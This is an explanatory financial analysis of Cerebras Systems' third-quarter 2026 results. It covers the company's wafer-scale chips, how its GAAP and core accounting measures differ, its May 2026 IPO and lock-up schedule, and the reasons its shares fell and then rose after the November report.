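# Cerebras's third-quarter 2026 results and the 17% rise in its shares

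## What Cerebras sells and how its accounts work

On 12 November 2026 Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of very large AI chips, published its results for July to September, raised its forecasts and disclosed a cloud deal with Microsoft. Its shares rose 17% as a result, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026). They rose even though the company also reported a loss of 67 cents a share, nearly five times the 14 cents analysts expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

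Part of the explanation is that Cerebras publishes two sets of figures, one under the official accounting rules and one using its own method, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what the company sells.

### The wafer-scale chip

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the disc into separate chips. The printing equipment limits each copy to 858 square millimetres. Cerebras's manufacturer, TSMC, instead connects a grid of 84 identical blocks with wiring across the strips where it would normally cut, making a single processor of 46,225 square millimetres. Cerebras's *Prospectus Summary* describes the processor as 58 times the size of the B200, a chip from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the usual hardware for AI.

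A chip that large will almost certainly contain flaws, and for decades this kept anyone from selling one. Cerebras prints about 970,000 tiny cores on each chip, switches on 900,000 and routes the wiring around the bad ones. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that nearly every wafer ends up usable, though each batch needs its own printing masks, which adds materially to the cost.

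The main benefit of the wafer's size is room for memory. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and it does very little arithmetic on each one. The speed a single user sees therefore depends mostly on how fast the memory delivers data. Most AI chips keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Cerebras keeps them in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory that is part of the processor. SRAM is bulky, so a large ordinary chip has space for only a few hundred megabytes of it, while the wafer holds 44 gigabytes.

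Cerebras states a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second for the wafer, 2,625 times that of Nvidia's B200 package, which implies about 8 terabytes a second for the Nvidia part. One B200 package would need about 5 milliseconds to read a 40-gigabyte model once, which caps a single user at about 200 tokens a second. The wafer would need about 2 microseconds. Operators don't get a 2,625-fold gain in practice, because other limits take over well before then and because they spread a model across many GPUs, combining their bandwidth. In its prospectus, Cerebras claimed up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU systems. Cerebras (2026) raised the claim to 30 times when it announced its CS-4 system in August. The CS-4 is a rack of three wafers, each with double the earlier bandwidth and the same 44 gigabytes of memory.

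Because the memory is inside the wafer, Cerebras does not need HBM stacks or CoWoS, the packaging process TSMC uses to mount a processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base. In its second-quarter release, Cerebras (2026) described this as a supply advantage, because HBM, CoWoS and 3-nanometre production were all scarce and its 5-nanometre wafer uses none of them. The memory shortage still affects the company, because each CS-3, the system before the CS-4, works alongside a server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory. When memory prices rose, Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000 per rack.

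The design also limits capacity. A current GPU package carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than six times what the wafer holds, and the CS-3's external links ran at only 150 gigabytes a second. A big model has to be spread over many wafers, with a few layers on each. GPUs can also serve many users from one reading of the weights, so they keep the advantage in total output per dollar. Xie and colleagues doubted in May that Cerebras could serve large models economically. A month later Cerebras (2026), in its first-quarter release, reported customer trials of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at close to 1,000 tokens a second. The trials show that the hardware can run such a model fast, but not how much it costs to do so. Cerebras is betting that customers will pay extra for speed. There is some evidence that they do, since Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a version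 of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast.

### Selling systems and renting out computing

A customer can buy Cerebras systems and install them in its own building. Cerebras then books the whole price as hardware revenue when the customer takes control of the machine. A customer can also pay to use systems that stay with Cerebras, by the token, by the week or month, or by reserving capacity for a longer term. Cerebras books this income as cloud revenue gradually, as it delivers the service. Cerebras (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that, from January to March 2026, it booked $82.3 million of its $82.8 million in "cloud and other services" revenue over time and all $110.6 million of its hardware revenue at single points in time.

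Suppose a system sells for $3 million or rents for $1 million a year. A sale adds $3 million to one quarter's revenue, while a rental adds $250,000 to each quarter it lasts. When a company moves from selling to renting, its revenue will look small for a while compared with the business it has already signed, but it will also vary less from quarter to quarter. In the final prospectus for its share sale, Cerebras (2026) described hardware revenue as "lumpier". Hardware revenue fell from $110.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $54.1 million in the second, although nearly half of that drop came from an accounting deduction for customer warrants, which the next part explains.

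Renting out its machines also requires Cerebras to spend earlier than selling them does. Cerebras' *Risk Factors* states that the cloud inference service began in 2024 and required investment in data center capacity that hardware sales had not. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $549 million on property and equipment, three times as much as a year earlier. Where its own sites are not ready, it rents space from others. MarketBeat (2026), summarizing the June earnings call, reported that management expected this to reduce the cloud business's margin temporarily.

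### GAAP figures and core figures

US-listed companies must keep their official accounts under GAAP, the country's standard accounting rules. Cerebras also reports what it calls core figures, which mainly leave out the cost of customer warrants, employees' pay in shares (stock-based compensation), the data center costs it passes on to customers, and the payroll tax on shares that staff received at the public offering.

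A customer warrant is a right to buy Cerebras shares at a set price, often close to zero, that the company gives a customer as part of a deal. Under GAAP the warrant is a discount, so Cerebras must subtract its value from what the customer pays when reporting revenue. Pass-through revenue is what Cerebras bills a customer for building rent and power that it pays for on the customer's behalf. Under GAAP Cerebras counts the whole bill as revenue, although it keeps almost none of it.

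An invented example shows both effects.

1. A customer agrees to pay $100 million for computing over five years, or $20 million a year.
2. Cerebras gives the customer a warrant for one million shares at one cent each. The shares trade at $10, so the warrant is worth about $10 million, a tenth of the contract.
3. Cerebras records that $10 million as an asset and deducts it from revenue in step with sales. Each year's $20 million loses a tenth, $2 million.
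4. Cerebras also pays $5 million a year for the customer's data center space and power, and bills the customer $5 million for it.

| One year of the invented contract | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fees for computing | 20 |
| Warrant deduction | −2 |
| Pass-through revenue | +5 |
| **GAAP revenue** | **23** |
| Take out pass-through revenue | −5 |
| Add back warrant deduction | +2 |
| **Core revenue** | **20** |

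The same adjustments change the margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. If running the computing costs $12 million a year, core gross profit is $8 million on $20 million of revenue, a gross margin of 40%. GAAP gross profit is $6 million ($23 million less $12 million and less the $5 million of data center costs), a margin of 26%. The GAAP margin is lower because the warrant reduced profit by $2 million and the pass-through billing added revenue but no profit. Operating margin also subtracts running costs such as research, sales and administration, but not interest or tax. Most of the share pay is included in those running costs.

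In Cerebras's accounts, either pass-through billing or the warrant deduction can have the larger effect. GAAP revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $193.4 million, slightly above core revenue of $191.3 million, because pass-through billing outweighed a warrant deduction of $2.1 million. In the second quarter the deduction rose to $44.3 million, and GAAP revenue was $180.1 million, below core revenue of $209.9 million. More deductions will follow, because at the end of June the balance sheet held about $1.13 billion of customer warrants that Cerebras had yet to deduct from revenue.

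### Guidance, consensus and backlog

In its August guidance (a company's own published forecast), Cerebras forecast third-quarter core revenue of $214 million to $216 million, a core gross margin of 38% to 40% and a core operating margin of −25% to −23%. It gives guidance only for core measures, not GAAP ones, saying it cannot reliably predict the items that separate the two.

Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts, which data firms collect. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that analysts in its Visible Alpha service expected $832 million of non-GAAP revenue from Cerebras in 2026. A consensus is only useful when compared with a result on the same basis, and in November two outlets compared the same consensus with different measures of revenue. 24/7 Wall St. set GAAP revenue of $210.8 million against a consensus of $214.7 million and reported a narrow miss. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元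 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese news flash, set core revenue of $230.9 million against the same figure and reported a beat. Yicai very probably used the right measure. The consensus falls within the range Cerebras had given for core revenue, so analysts were almost certainly forecasting core revenue.

Remaining performance obligations (RPO), often called the backlog, are contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognized. Cerebras had $25.0 billion at the end of March, much of it from one contract with OpenAI. It expected to recognize about 16% ($4 billion) within two years, another 45% in the next two years, and the rest later. The dates can slip because they depend on when Cerebras delivers and when the customer wants delivery. The backlog also includes some pass-through billing for the first 250 megawatts of OpenAI's capacity, so part of it will never count as core revenue.

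### The argument over the core figures

The second quarter shows the case for them most clearly. GAAP revenue fell 7% from the quarter before, while core revenue rose 10%. Most of the difference came from warrants, but a reader with only the GAAP figure would have thought the business was shrinking. Cerebras argues that the warrant deduction depends on share valuations and on when customers choose to take capacity, and has little to do with the price or volume of what it sells. In the invented contract, a share price of $30 instead of $10 on the grant date would have tripled the deduction without changing the amount of computing sold or the cash paid for it.

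Stock-based compensation distorts the accounts even more. Cerebras had promised employees shares that could become theirs only after an event such as a public offering. The company went public in May, and stock-based compensation rose from $9.6 million in the first quarter to $377.0 million in the second. The second-quarter operating margin was −265% under GAAP and −16% on the core measure. Few people would use the GAAP margin to judge the company's day-to-day operations.

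But these items do dilute shareholders' stakes. If the company in the example had 99 million shares before the customer used its warrant, it has 100 million afterwards, and it has received almost nothing for the extra million. Each earlier holder's stake shrinks by 1%. At the end of March, Cerebras had outstanding warrants for 29.0 million shares and employee options for 27.2 million, compared with roughly 220 million Class A and Class B shares after the public offering. Xie and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could end up with as much as 12% of the company. The loss per share doesn't reflect this potential dilution, because accounting rules leave out potential new shares when a company is losing money (spreading a loss over more shares would make it look smaller).

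The company's claim that warrants have nothing to do with pricing is also hard to accept. If Cerebras had offered the customer in the example a 10% cash discount, core revenue would have been $18 million a year. It gave the same value in shares instead, and core revenue is $20 million because that measure does not deduct discounts given in stock. Dropping the pass-through items is much easier to defend, since it lowers reported revenue and removes business on which Cerebras earns almost nothing. In the second quarter it billed $14.5 million for these items, which cost it $14.1 million.

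Core revenue is therefore the better measure of how much computing Cerebras sells from quarter to quarter, but it is a poor measure of what shareholders keep. Share-based pay was still $155.1 million in the third quarter, after the surge around the public offering, which suggests that it is not just a temporary expense. It can also require cash. In the first half of 2026, Cerebras paid $416.7 million for tax withholding tied to the offering and to an earlier buyback of employees' shares, which was more than its GAAP revenue for the period.

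## From the May 2026 share sale to the eve of the November report

Cerebras sold shares to the public at $185 each in May 2026. The shares closed at $97.75 on 12 November, shortly before the company published its third-quarter results. Between those dates, Cerebras twice reported that core revenue had roughly doubled in a year, and the shares fell sharply both times.

### The share sale

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company and its banks collect orders from investors, then set a fixed price for the shares just before trading starts on an exchange. As orders grew, Cerebras raised its proposed range from $115 to $125 a share to between $150 and $160, then set the price at $185 on 13 May, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. The final price was 54% above the middle of the original range. The banks also took up an option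 on 4.5 million extra shares. Cerebras (2026) announced on 15 May that it had sold 34.5 million shares for about $6.38 billion before fees.

Trading began on 14 May at $350. The shares closed that day at $311.07, 68% above the offering price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026). Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) put the company's closing market value at $67 billion. Other reports gave nearly $95 billion or more than $100 billion. They probably used a higher price from earlier in the day and counted shares that customers and employees could still acquire through warrants and options, because the existing shares were worth only about $75 billion even at $350 each.

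The lower figure was still about 80 times the $832 million in revenue that analysts expected for 2026. Buyers were paying for contracts that Cerebras had signed but barely begun to fulfill, above all the one with OpenAI, which the company valued at more than $20 billion.

There was also very little stock to buy. The 34.5 million shares made up about 16% of the company and less than 1% of the votes, since earlier holders' Class B shares carry 20 votes each. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that few shares would be available at first and that later sales by existing holders could push the price down. Many eager buyers were competing for this small supply, so the first day's price was a poor guide to what the whole company was worth.

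At the first day's closing price, the same shares would have raised another $4.3 billion. The price fell below $185 within six weeks, though, so the first-day gain alone doesn't show that Cerebras sold them too cheaply.

### The lock-up

A lock-up is an agreement that stops existing holders from selling for a period after an IPO, typically 180 days. It often ends for everyone on the same day, but Cerebras freed the shares in steps, as its *Investor FAQs* explains, and published the schedule in the prospectus before trading began. The dates below follow from that schedule and the company's earnings dates.

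| Date in 2026 | Shares freed (millions, at most) |
|---|---|
| 14 and 15 May | 5.0 |
| 25 June | 27.7 |
| 14 August | 36.4 |
| 19 August | 14.6 |
| 2 September | 14.6 |
| 16 September | 14.6 |
| 30 September | 19.4 |
| 14 October | 19.4 |
| 28 October | 19.4 |
| 9 November | about 47 |

The May releases covered only employees below executive rank. Half of those shares would be released only if the stock closed its first day above 133% of the offering price, or about $246, which it easily did.

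Cerebras gave no number for the final release, but it works out to about 47 million shares. The earlier steps freed 78.5% of each holder's eligible shares, leaving 21.5% of a total pool of about 218 million. These share counts are upper limits, because the pool includes shares that employees could get only by exercising options or completing more months of service.

The releases still greatly increased the number of shares that could trade. The limit rose to 118 million after the 19 August release, more than three times the number sold in the IPO, and to about 250 million by 9 November. The June and mid-August releases each came on the second trading day after results, so it is hard to separate their effect on the share price from that of the results.

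### The first-quarter report

Cerebras published its first results as a listed company on 23 June, after the market closed. Core revenue for January to March was $191.3 million, up 92% from a year earlier, and the core operating loss was $3.5 million. *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026) reported falling shares that evening. They were down 19% and below the IPO price shortly before the next day's close, according to *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026), a news flash on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

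Those two facts together show that the shares closed at no more than about $230 on 23 June. That was at least a quarter below their first-day closing price, and the company had not yet reported anything.

Cerebras's full-year revenue forecast probably didn't cause the June fall. In its first-quarter release, the company forecast core revenue of $855 million to $865 million for the year, more than the $832 million analysts expected. But it expected its core gross margin to drop from 47% in the first quarter to between 36% and 38% in the second, and its core operating margin to drop from about −2% to about −31%. It also expected second-quarter core revenue of about $194 million, barely more than in the first.

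An investor could reasonably have found this alarming. The case for an 80-fold valuation depended on very fast growth and good margins, and Cerebras was now forecasting a quarter with almost no growth and a gross margin about ten points lower. Management attributed the lower margin to the cost of rented data center space and called the effect temporary. The annual forecast also implied slower growth. Revenue had risen 92% in the first quarter, and Cerebras expected a 69% rise for the whole year, which works out at about 55% for the second half.

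The other possible explanation is the release of shares from the lock-up. On 25 June, the day after the fall, directors, executives and outside investors became free to sell up to 27.7 million shares. Fewer than 40 million could trade before then. Anyone who expected them to sell had a reason to sell first. But investors already knew the release date, so the new margin forecast better explains such a sudden fall, though the coming supply may well have made it worse.

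### The second-quarter report

By 12 August the shares had recovered to about $261, 41% above the offering price. That evening Cerebras published second-quarter results that beat its own forecasts on every core measure.

| | First quarter | Forecast for second quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core revenue ($ million) | 191.3 | about 194 | 209.9 |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 36% to 38% | 41% |
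| Core operating margin | −2% | −32% to −30% | −16% |
| GAAP revenue ($ million) | 193.4 | none given | 180.1 |
| GAAP net loss ($ million) | 14.0 | none given | 450.5 |

Core revenue had grown 103% in a year, but Cerebras made a large net loss, most of which came from the listing. Stock-based compensation accounted for $377.0 million of the loss, payroll tax on the shares that staff received at the IPO for $22.8 million, and the deduction for customer warrants for $44.3 million. Without those items the loss would have been about $6 million. The profit of $309.5 million a year earlier is not a useful comparison either, because it came from a one-off accounting gain of $363 million on a contract to sell shares.

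The shares fell anyway, and were down more than 18% before the market opened on 13 August and about 12% late in the session. Journalists disagreed about whether the results were good. SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) presented the fall as puzzling, while Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* attributed it to missed expectations and a drop in hardware sales.

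The most detailed account is a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026). Reuters gave these reasons for the slump: revenue had missed analysts' estimates, hardware revenue had fallen from $70.3 million to $54.1 million in a year, and the adjusted gross margin had fallen from 46.5% to 40.6% in a quarter.

Two of those reasons are weaker than they look. Reuters did not give the revenue estimate that Cerebras was said to have missed. Analysts usually forecast close to a company's own guidance, and Cerebras had guided to $194 million of core revenue. Its core revenue beat that figure by 8%, and only its GAAP revenue, $180.1 million, fell short. The reported miss therefore very probably came from comparing GAAP revenue with a forecast of core revenue, the same mismatch that produced contradictory headlines in November.

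The decline in hardware revenue is also an effect of GAAP. Cerebras deducted $28.0 million for customer warrants from hardware revenue in the quarter and nothing a year earlier. Before that deduction, hardware revenue rose 17%, from $70.3 million to $82.1 million, according to the company's second-quarter release. The $82.1 million was about 26% below the first quarter's $111.6 million, but hardware sales fluctuate from quarter to quarter.

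Gross margin did fall, and it fell further in the cloud business, which mattered most. Core cloud revenue rose 60% in one quarter, from $79.8 million to $127.7 million, while its core gross margin fell from 53% to 42%. In the same release, Cerebras forecast another small fall in total margin for the third quarter and revenue growth of only about 2%.

Expectations had also risen. The shares had gained more than 40% since late June, so beating a cautious forecast was no longer enough to satisfy investors. Analysts hardly changed their views. Citi and Mizuho cut their price targets slightly, and the median target was still 15% above the closing price before the fall. Morgan Stanley's analysts called execution "the key debate", meaning whether Cerebras could build capacity quickly enough to deliver what it had sold. The company had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity running or under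 contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and it planned to raise manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026.

As in June, a lock-up release was due the following day. This one covered up to 36.4 million shares, more than any earlier release.

### From $210 to $97.75

The shares swung sharply for the rest of August. According to a report carried by the brokerage Webull, they rose 15% on Monday, 17 August, and fell 12.7% the next day, ending almost where they had started. By early September they traded at about $210.

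No single source traces the fall in the share price that followed, but news reports give enough prices and percentage changes to reconstruct it. Figures marked "calculated" come from a reported price or percentage change on a nearby date.

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Early September | about $210 |
| 25 September | about $208 (calculated) |
| 2 October | about $166 (calculated) |
| 9 October | $164.17 |
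| 12 October, during trading | about $152 |
| 6 November | about $90 (calculated) |
| 11 November | about $102 (calculated) |
| 12 November | $97.75 |

The shares fell in two stages. They were at most a couple of dollars lower in late September than at the start of the month, but then lost 20% in one week and, after a short pause, another 41% between 12 October and 6 November. Some of the explanations that commentators offered fit these dates better than others.

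#### OpenAI, Nvidia and Ultrafast

The share-price move in the week that ended on 2 October has the clearest cause. It involved Ultrafast, a service on which OpenAI runs a model much faster than normal for customers who pay extra. The service began on Cerebras hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) announced it on Cerebras's website on 13 August, the day the shares fell after the results. Ultrafast ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, at first for a select group of customers.

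Ultrafast's importance to investors went far beyond its revenue. Cerebras had bet that customers would pay extra for speed, and OpenAI, the world's best-known AI company, was now charging extra for it on Cerebras machines. Investors' hopes were still rising in late September, when the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried a report that OpenAI was considering a $500 subscription built around its fastest services and might use Cerebras computing for it.

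OpenAI then introduced an Ultrafast mode for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and ran it on Nvidia GPUs. Cerebras's shares fell 20% that week to their lowest level since the IPO, according to 杨's Wallstreetcn article *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, which drew on CNBC reporting.

OpenAI chose Nvidia for that model, and investors inferred that OpenAI was starting to move its most important work away from Cerebras. Citi's analysts thought this conclusion was premature. They expected AI labs to launch their newest models on in-house chips and later move them to outside providers such as Cerebras. They left their revenue forecasts for Cerebras through 2028 unchanged.

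Citi's argument is reasonable as far as the contract goes. OpenAI had agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing over several years, and nobody reported that it had reduced or cancelled any of it. But the argument doesn't address the more serious worry that, if GPUs can run a new model fast enough for OpenAI to sell it as Ultrafast, the speed advantage that justifies Cerebras's prices may be smaller than investors had thought. How much smaller depends on how the Nvidia version's speed compares with 750 tokens a second and how long OpenAI keeps the model on GPUs.

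Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on Friday 2 October. He called Cerebras a "close partner" and wrote that the companies were working together deeply on speed. The following Monday the shares rose by as much as 9.5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). now財經's *OpenAI CEO稱親密合作夥伴 Cerebras股價漲逾11%*, a Hong Kong report, recorded a high of $185.29, a gain of 11.3%, before the price eased to $178.83.

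Altman was not neutral, since OpenAI had lent Cerebras $1 billion and held warrants for its shares. He also did not commit OpenAI to anything. The shares lost their gains within the week, closing on Friday 9 October at $164.17, slightly below their price before his post had any effect. Byerly (2026) reported in *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Sets New 12-Month Low* that they fell to a new low of about $152 on Monday 12 October.

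The Ultrafast news therefore explains much of the $42 that the shares lost in the week to 2 October, and it may have left investors more nervous afterwards. It less easily explains the $62 fall between 12 October and 6 November, when there were no further reports of OpenAI moving work to Nvidia.

#### Selling by insiders

The lock-up explanation is attractive because it covers the whole period, but that is also its weakness. From 2 September to 28 October, Cerebras released as many as 87 million shares from the lock-up in five stages. Byerly counted 2.1 million shares traded by midday on 12 October, a day of heavy losses. The release two days later allowed holders to sell up to 19.4 million, about nine times as many.

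From mid-August the releases came no more than two weeks apart, so every trading day was within a week of one, and a fall on any date would have seemed to match a release. This makes the actual falls easy to match. The shares dropped 12.7% on 18 August, a day before a release. The bad week for Ultrafast included the release of 30 September, and the low of 12 October came two days before the next one.

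A count of the shares that insiders sold would settle the matter, but no public count exists. Directors and senior executives must report their trades, but ordinary employees and most early investors need not report each sale. Four senior executives sold about $20 million of shares on 18 August, including $5.9 million by the chief executive, Andrew Feldman. These sales attracted attention, but they are weak evidence. InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling* noted that the executives sold to cover tax on share awards, and such sales have little to do with what an executive thinks of the share price.

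The final release is the best natural test of the theory, and the result goes against its simplest version. On 9 November all the remaining shares became free to sell, about 47 million by the calculation above, more than on any earlier date. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) reports that the shares rose 12.7% between the close on 6 November and the close on 11 November, while Nvidia's fell 6.9%.

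The lock-up theory can plausibly explain the rise. Investors had known the release dates since May, so those who feared heavy selling would have sold before 9 November and bought back afterwards. But the theory then fits a fall before a release and a rise after it, and a fall after a release would have supported it too. The lock-up still very likely contributed something, though how much is a guess. The number of shares free to trade more than doubled between late August and 9 November, and many of the holders had bought long before the IPO at far lower prices.

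The staged releases helped insiders who sold early. A single 180-day lock-up would have kept them all from selling until it ended, when the shares stood at about half the offering price. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* made this comparison for Anthropic's staff in early November.

#### Doubts about funding and the fall in technology shares

Commentators also connected the slide to doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for so many data centers. Cerebras is unusually exposed to these doubts because most of its backlog comes from OpenAI, which relies on investors for much of the money it spends, and most of the revenue is years away. Rising interest rates make it more expensive to borrow for construction and reduce the present value of distant profits.

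There is some evidence that this affected the shares before the autumn. The report on Webull attributed the fall of 18 August to a jump in bond yields, which hurt fast-growing technology companies in general. Claims that demand for computing had peaked were evidently circulating by early September, when a Wallstreetcn headline presented strong orders at AMD, another chipmaker, as an answer to them. But the shares were still near $208 in late September, so these worries can't have been enough on their own to bring them down.

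There is good evidence that AI shares fell more widely after 12 October. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia closed on 11 November about 29% below its October peak. Given its fall over the preceding days, it must have been about 24% below the peak on 6 November. By then, Cerebras had lost 41% since 12 October. Shares in a young company with large losses and one dominant customer normally rise and fall more than those of its industry's leader, so the wider fall can explain a good part of the 41%. The lock-up and lingering worry about OpenAI could account for the rest.

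It is much less certain that doubts about funding caused the wider fall. The Information described the losses of Wednesday 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, as an "election-driven sell-off in tech stocks". Another of its headlines, "Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry", suggests that investors feared what Democratic gains would mean for data center construction. That political worry would hurt Cerebras even if every customer had plenty of money. OpenAI's funding news was ambiguous. 杨 reported in October that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company seeking investment at that valuation still needs cash, but it has reason to think investors will provide it.

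### The price before the results

At $97.75, the roughly 220 million shares that existed after the IPO were worth about $21.5 billion. That was about 24 times the core revenue that Cerebras expected for 2026, compared with about 80 times analysts' forecast on the first day of trading. It was also less than the $25.4 billion backlog of contracted revenue that the company had reported for the end of June. The shares were not necessarily cheap, because Cerebras would have to spend billions on machines and data centers to earn that revenue. Still, investors had lost much of their confidence in the company, even though its backlog had grown slightly between March and June and it had raised its forecast for the year.

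Citi's analysts thought the falling gross margin was the figure most likely to do further damage. They warned in October that another decline could hurt investors' confidence, particularly as the shares were still expensive.

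## The third-quarter results of 12 November 2026

Citi's analysts had singled out the gross margin in October, and one of the first news flashes on the results put it at 20%, far below a forecast of 35.7%. The same report contained record revenue, a net loss of $161.2 million under GAAP and a net profit of $29.8 million on the core measure. All of these results are correct, but the forecast almost certainly referred to a different kind of gross margin. Similar mismatches explain most of the contradictory headlines.

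### GAAP and core revenue

Under either method, revenue was the highest Cerebras had reported for a quarter.

| $ million | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP cloud revenue | 38.9 | 141.9 | +265% |
| GAAP hardware revenue | 96.8 | 68.9 | −29% |
| **GAAP revenue** | **135.7** | **210.8** | **+55%** |
| **Core revenue** | **about 136** | **230.9** | **+70%** |
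| GAAP net result | smaller loss | −161.2 | |
| Core net result | loss | +29.8 | |

The 2025 total comes from YCharts' data page *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)*. The 2025 core figure is calculated from the 70% growth reported in a Chinese newspaper article, 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). The two measures were almost equal a year ago but have since diverged by about $20 million, mainly because Cerebras now deducts large sums for customer warrants.

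Pass-through billing covers data center costs, so that entire adjustment belongs to the cloud business. The hardware share of the warrant deduction is the difference between GAAP and core hardware revenue, and the rest belongs to cloud.

| $ million, third quarter of 2026 | Hardware | Cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 68.9 | 141.9 | 210.8 |
| Take out pass-through revenue | 0 | −16.4 | −16.4 |
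| Add back warrant deduction | +17.1 | +19.3 | +36.4 |
| **Core revenue** | **86.0** | **144.9** | **230.9** |

(Some columns are out by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The warrant deduction was almost 16% of core revenue and 20% of core hardware revenue. For every dollar of equipment it sold, Cerebras gave up about 20 cents in its own shares, valued at their price on the day it granted the warrants. The deduction fell from $44.3 million in the second quarter to $36.4 million, but it is likely to grow again. At the third-quarter rate, Cerebras would need nearly eight years to deduct the $1.13 billion of warrants that remained at the end of June, and it plans to deliver much more computing each quarter than it does now.

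GAAP revenue grew more slowly than core revenue over the year. It grew faster than core revenue from the second quarter to the third, by 17% against 10%, because the warrant deduction shrank by about $8 million and pass-through billing rose by about $2 million. Those two changes made up nearly a third of the $30.7 million quarterly increase in GAAP revenue, and neither came from selling more computing.

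### Growth came from renting out computing

Cerebras's cloud revenue rose by $103 million in a year, while its hardware revenue fell by $28 million. All of the growth therefore came from renting out chips rather than selling them, although Wheatley attributed the rise in the shares partly to "surging AI chip revenue".

The phrase is defensible in one respect, since cloud customers rent the same wafers that hardware customers buy. But renting them out ties up far more of Cerebras's own money than selling them does.

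The quarterly figures show that the business changed quickly. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 are calculated from the twelve-month totals in *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, a stock-research page from InTickers.

| GAAP revenue, $ million | Cloud | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 38.9 | 96.8 |
| October to December 2025 | 49.8 | 121.7 |
| January to March 2026 | 82.8 | 110.6 |
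| April to June 2026 | 126.0 | 54.1 |
| July to September 2026 | 141.9 | 68.9 |

Cloud revenue made up about 30% of the total in 2025 and 67% in the latest quarter.

The table also shows that cloud revenue's quarterly growth slowed from 66% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52% in the second and 13% in the third. Annual growth has barely slowed so far, from the 281% that Cerebras (2026) reported in an August filing to 265%, because it is still measured against a time when the business was tiny. If cloud revenue kept growing at 13% a quarter, it would rise by a little over 60% in a year.

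One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Cerebras can only rent out machines once it has data center space for them, so cloud revenue tends to jump when a data center opens and then level off. Still, growth also slowed in the core figures, which remove accounting distortions. Core cloud revenue rose by $48 million in the second quarter and by $17 million in the third.

The 29% drop in hardware revenue is less serious than it looks, because part of it appears to come from a new deduction for warrants. Cerebras seems to have deducted little or nothing for warrants a year earlier, when GAAP and core revenue were almost the same. If so, hardware revenue before the deduction fell 11%, from about $97 million to $86 million. Core hardware revenue was also slightly higher than the second quarter's $82.1 million. In August, chief executive Andrew Feldman said that hardware sales naturally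 go up and down and that the company would keep both businesses (杨, *Cerebras大跌！硬件营收意外下滑，“挑战英伟达”之路遇需求波动*). The figures since then fit his description of hardware sales reasonably well.

### Hardware probably produced the beat

Core revenue beat analysts' average forecast of $214.7 million by $16.2 million, or 7.5%, and beat the midpoint of Cerebras's own forecast by about as much. The company had beaten its second-quarter forecast by 8%, so it seems to set its forecasts cautiously, although two quarters are a short record.

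The revenue surprise seems to have come from hardware, the shrinking side of the business. Yicai reported core hardware revenue of $86.0 million against a forecast of $64.6 million, and the $21.4 million difference is larger than the entire revenue beat. Subtracting the hardware forecast from the total forecast implies a cloud forecast of $150.1 million, and core cloud revenue was about $5 million below that.

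This subtraction is valid only if both forecasts use core revenue. Yicai did compare the hardware forecast with a core result, but news flashes often mix core and GAAP figures. GAAP hardware revenue was $68.9 million, close enough to the $64.6 million forecast to suggest that the forecast may have been for GAAP revenue. The table shows what analysts would have had to expect in each case. The right-hand column assumes that they predicted the warrant deduction correctly.

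| $ million | Hardware forecast was core | Hardware forecast was GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Implied forecast for core hardware | 64.6 | about 82 |
| Implied forecast for core cloud | 150.1 | about 133 |
| Implied cloud growth from second quarter | 18% | 4% |
| Cloud result compared with forecast | 5 below | 12 above |

The right-hand column is hard to believe. Core cloud revenue had just grown by 60% in a single quarter, and few analysts would then have forecast growth of 4%. The left-hand column implies that they expected hardware revenue to fall by 21%, but Cerebras had told them that total revenue would rise by only about 2%. If they expected cloud revenue to keep growing quickly, they had to expect other revenue to fall.

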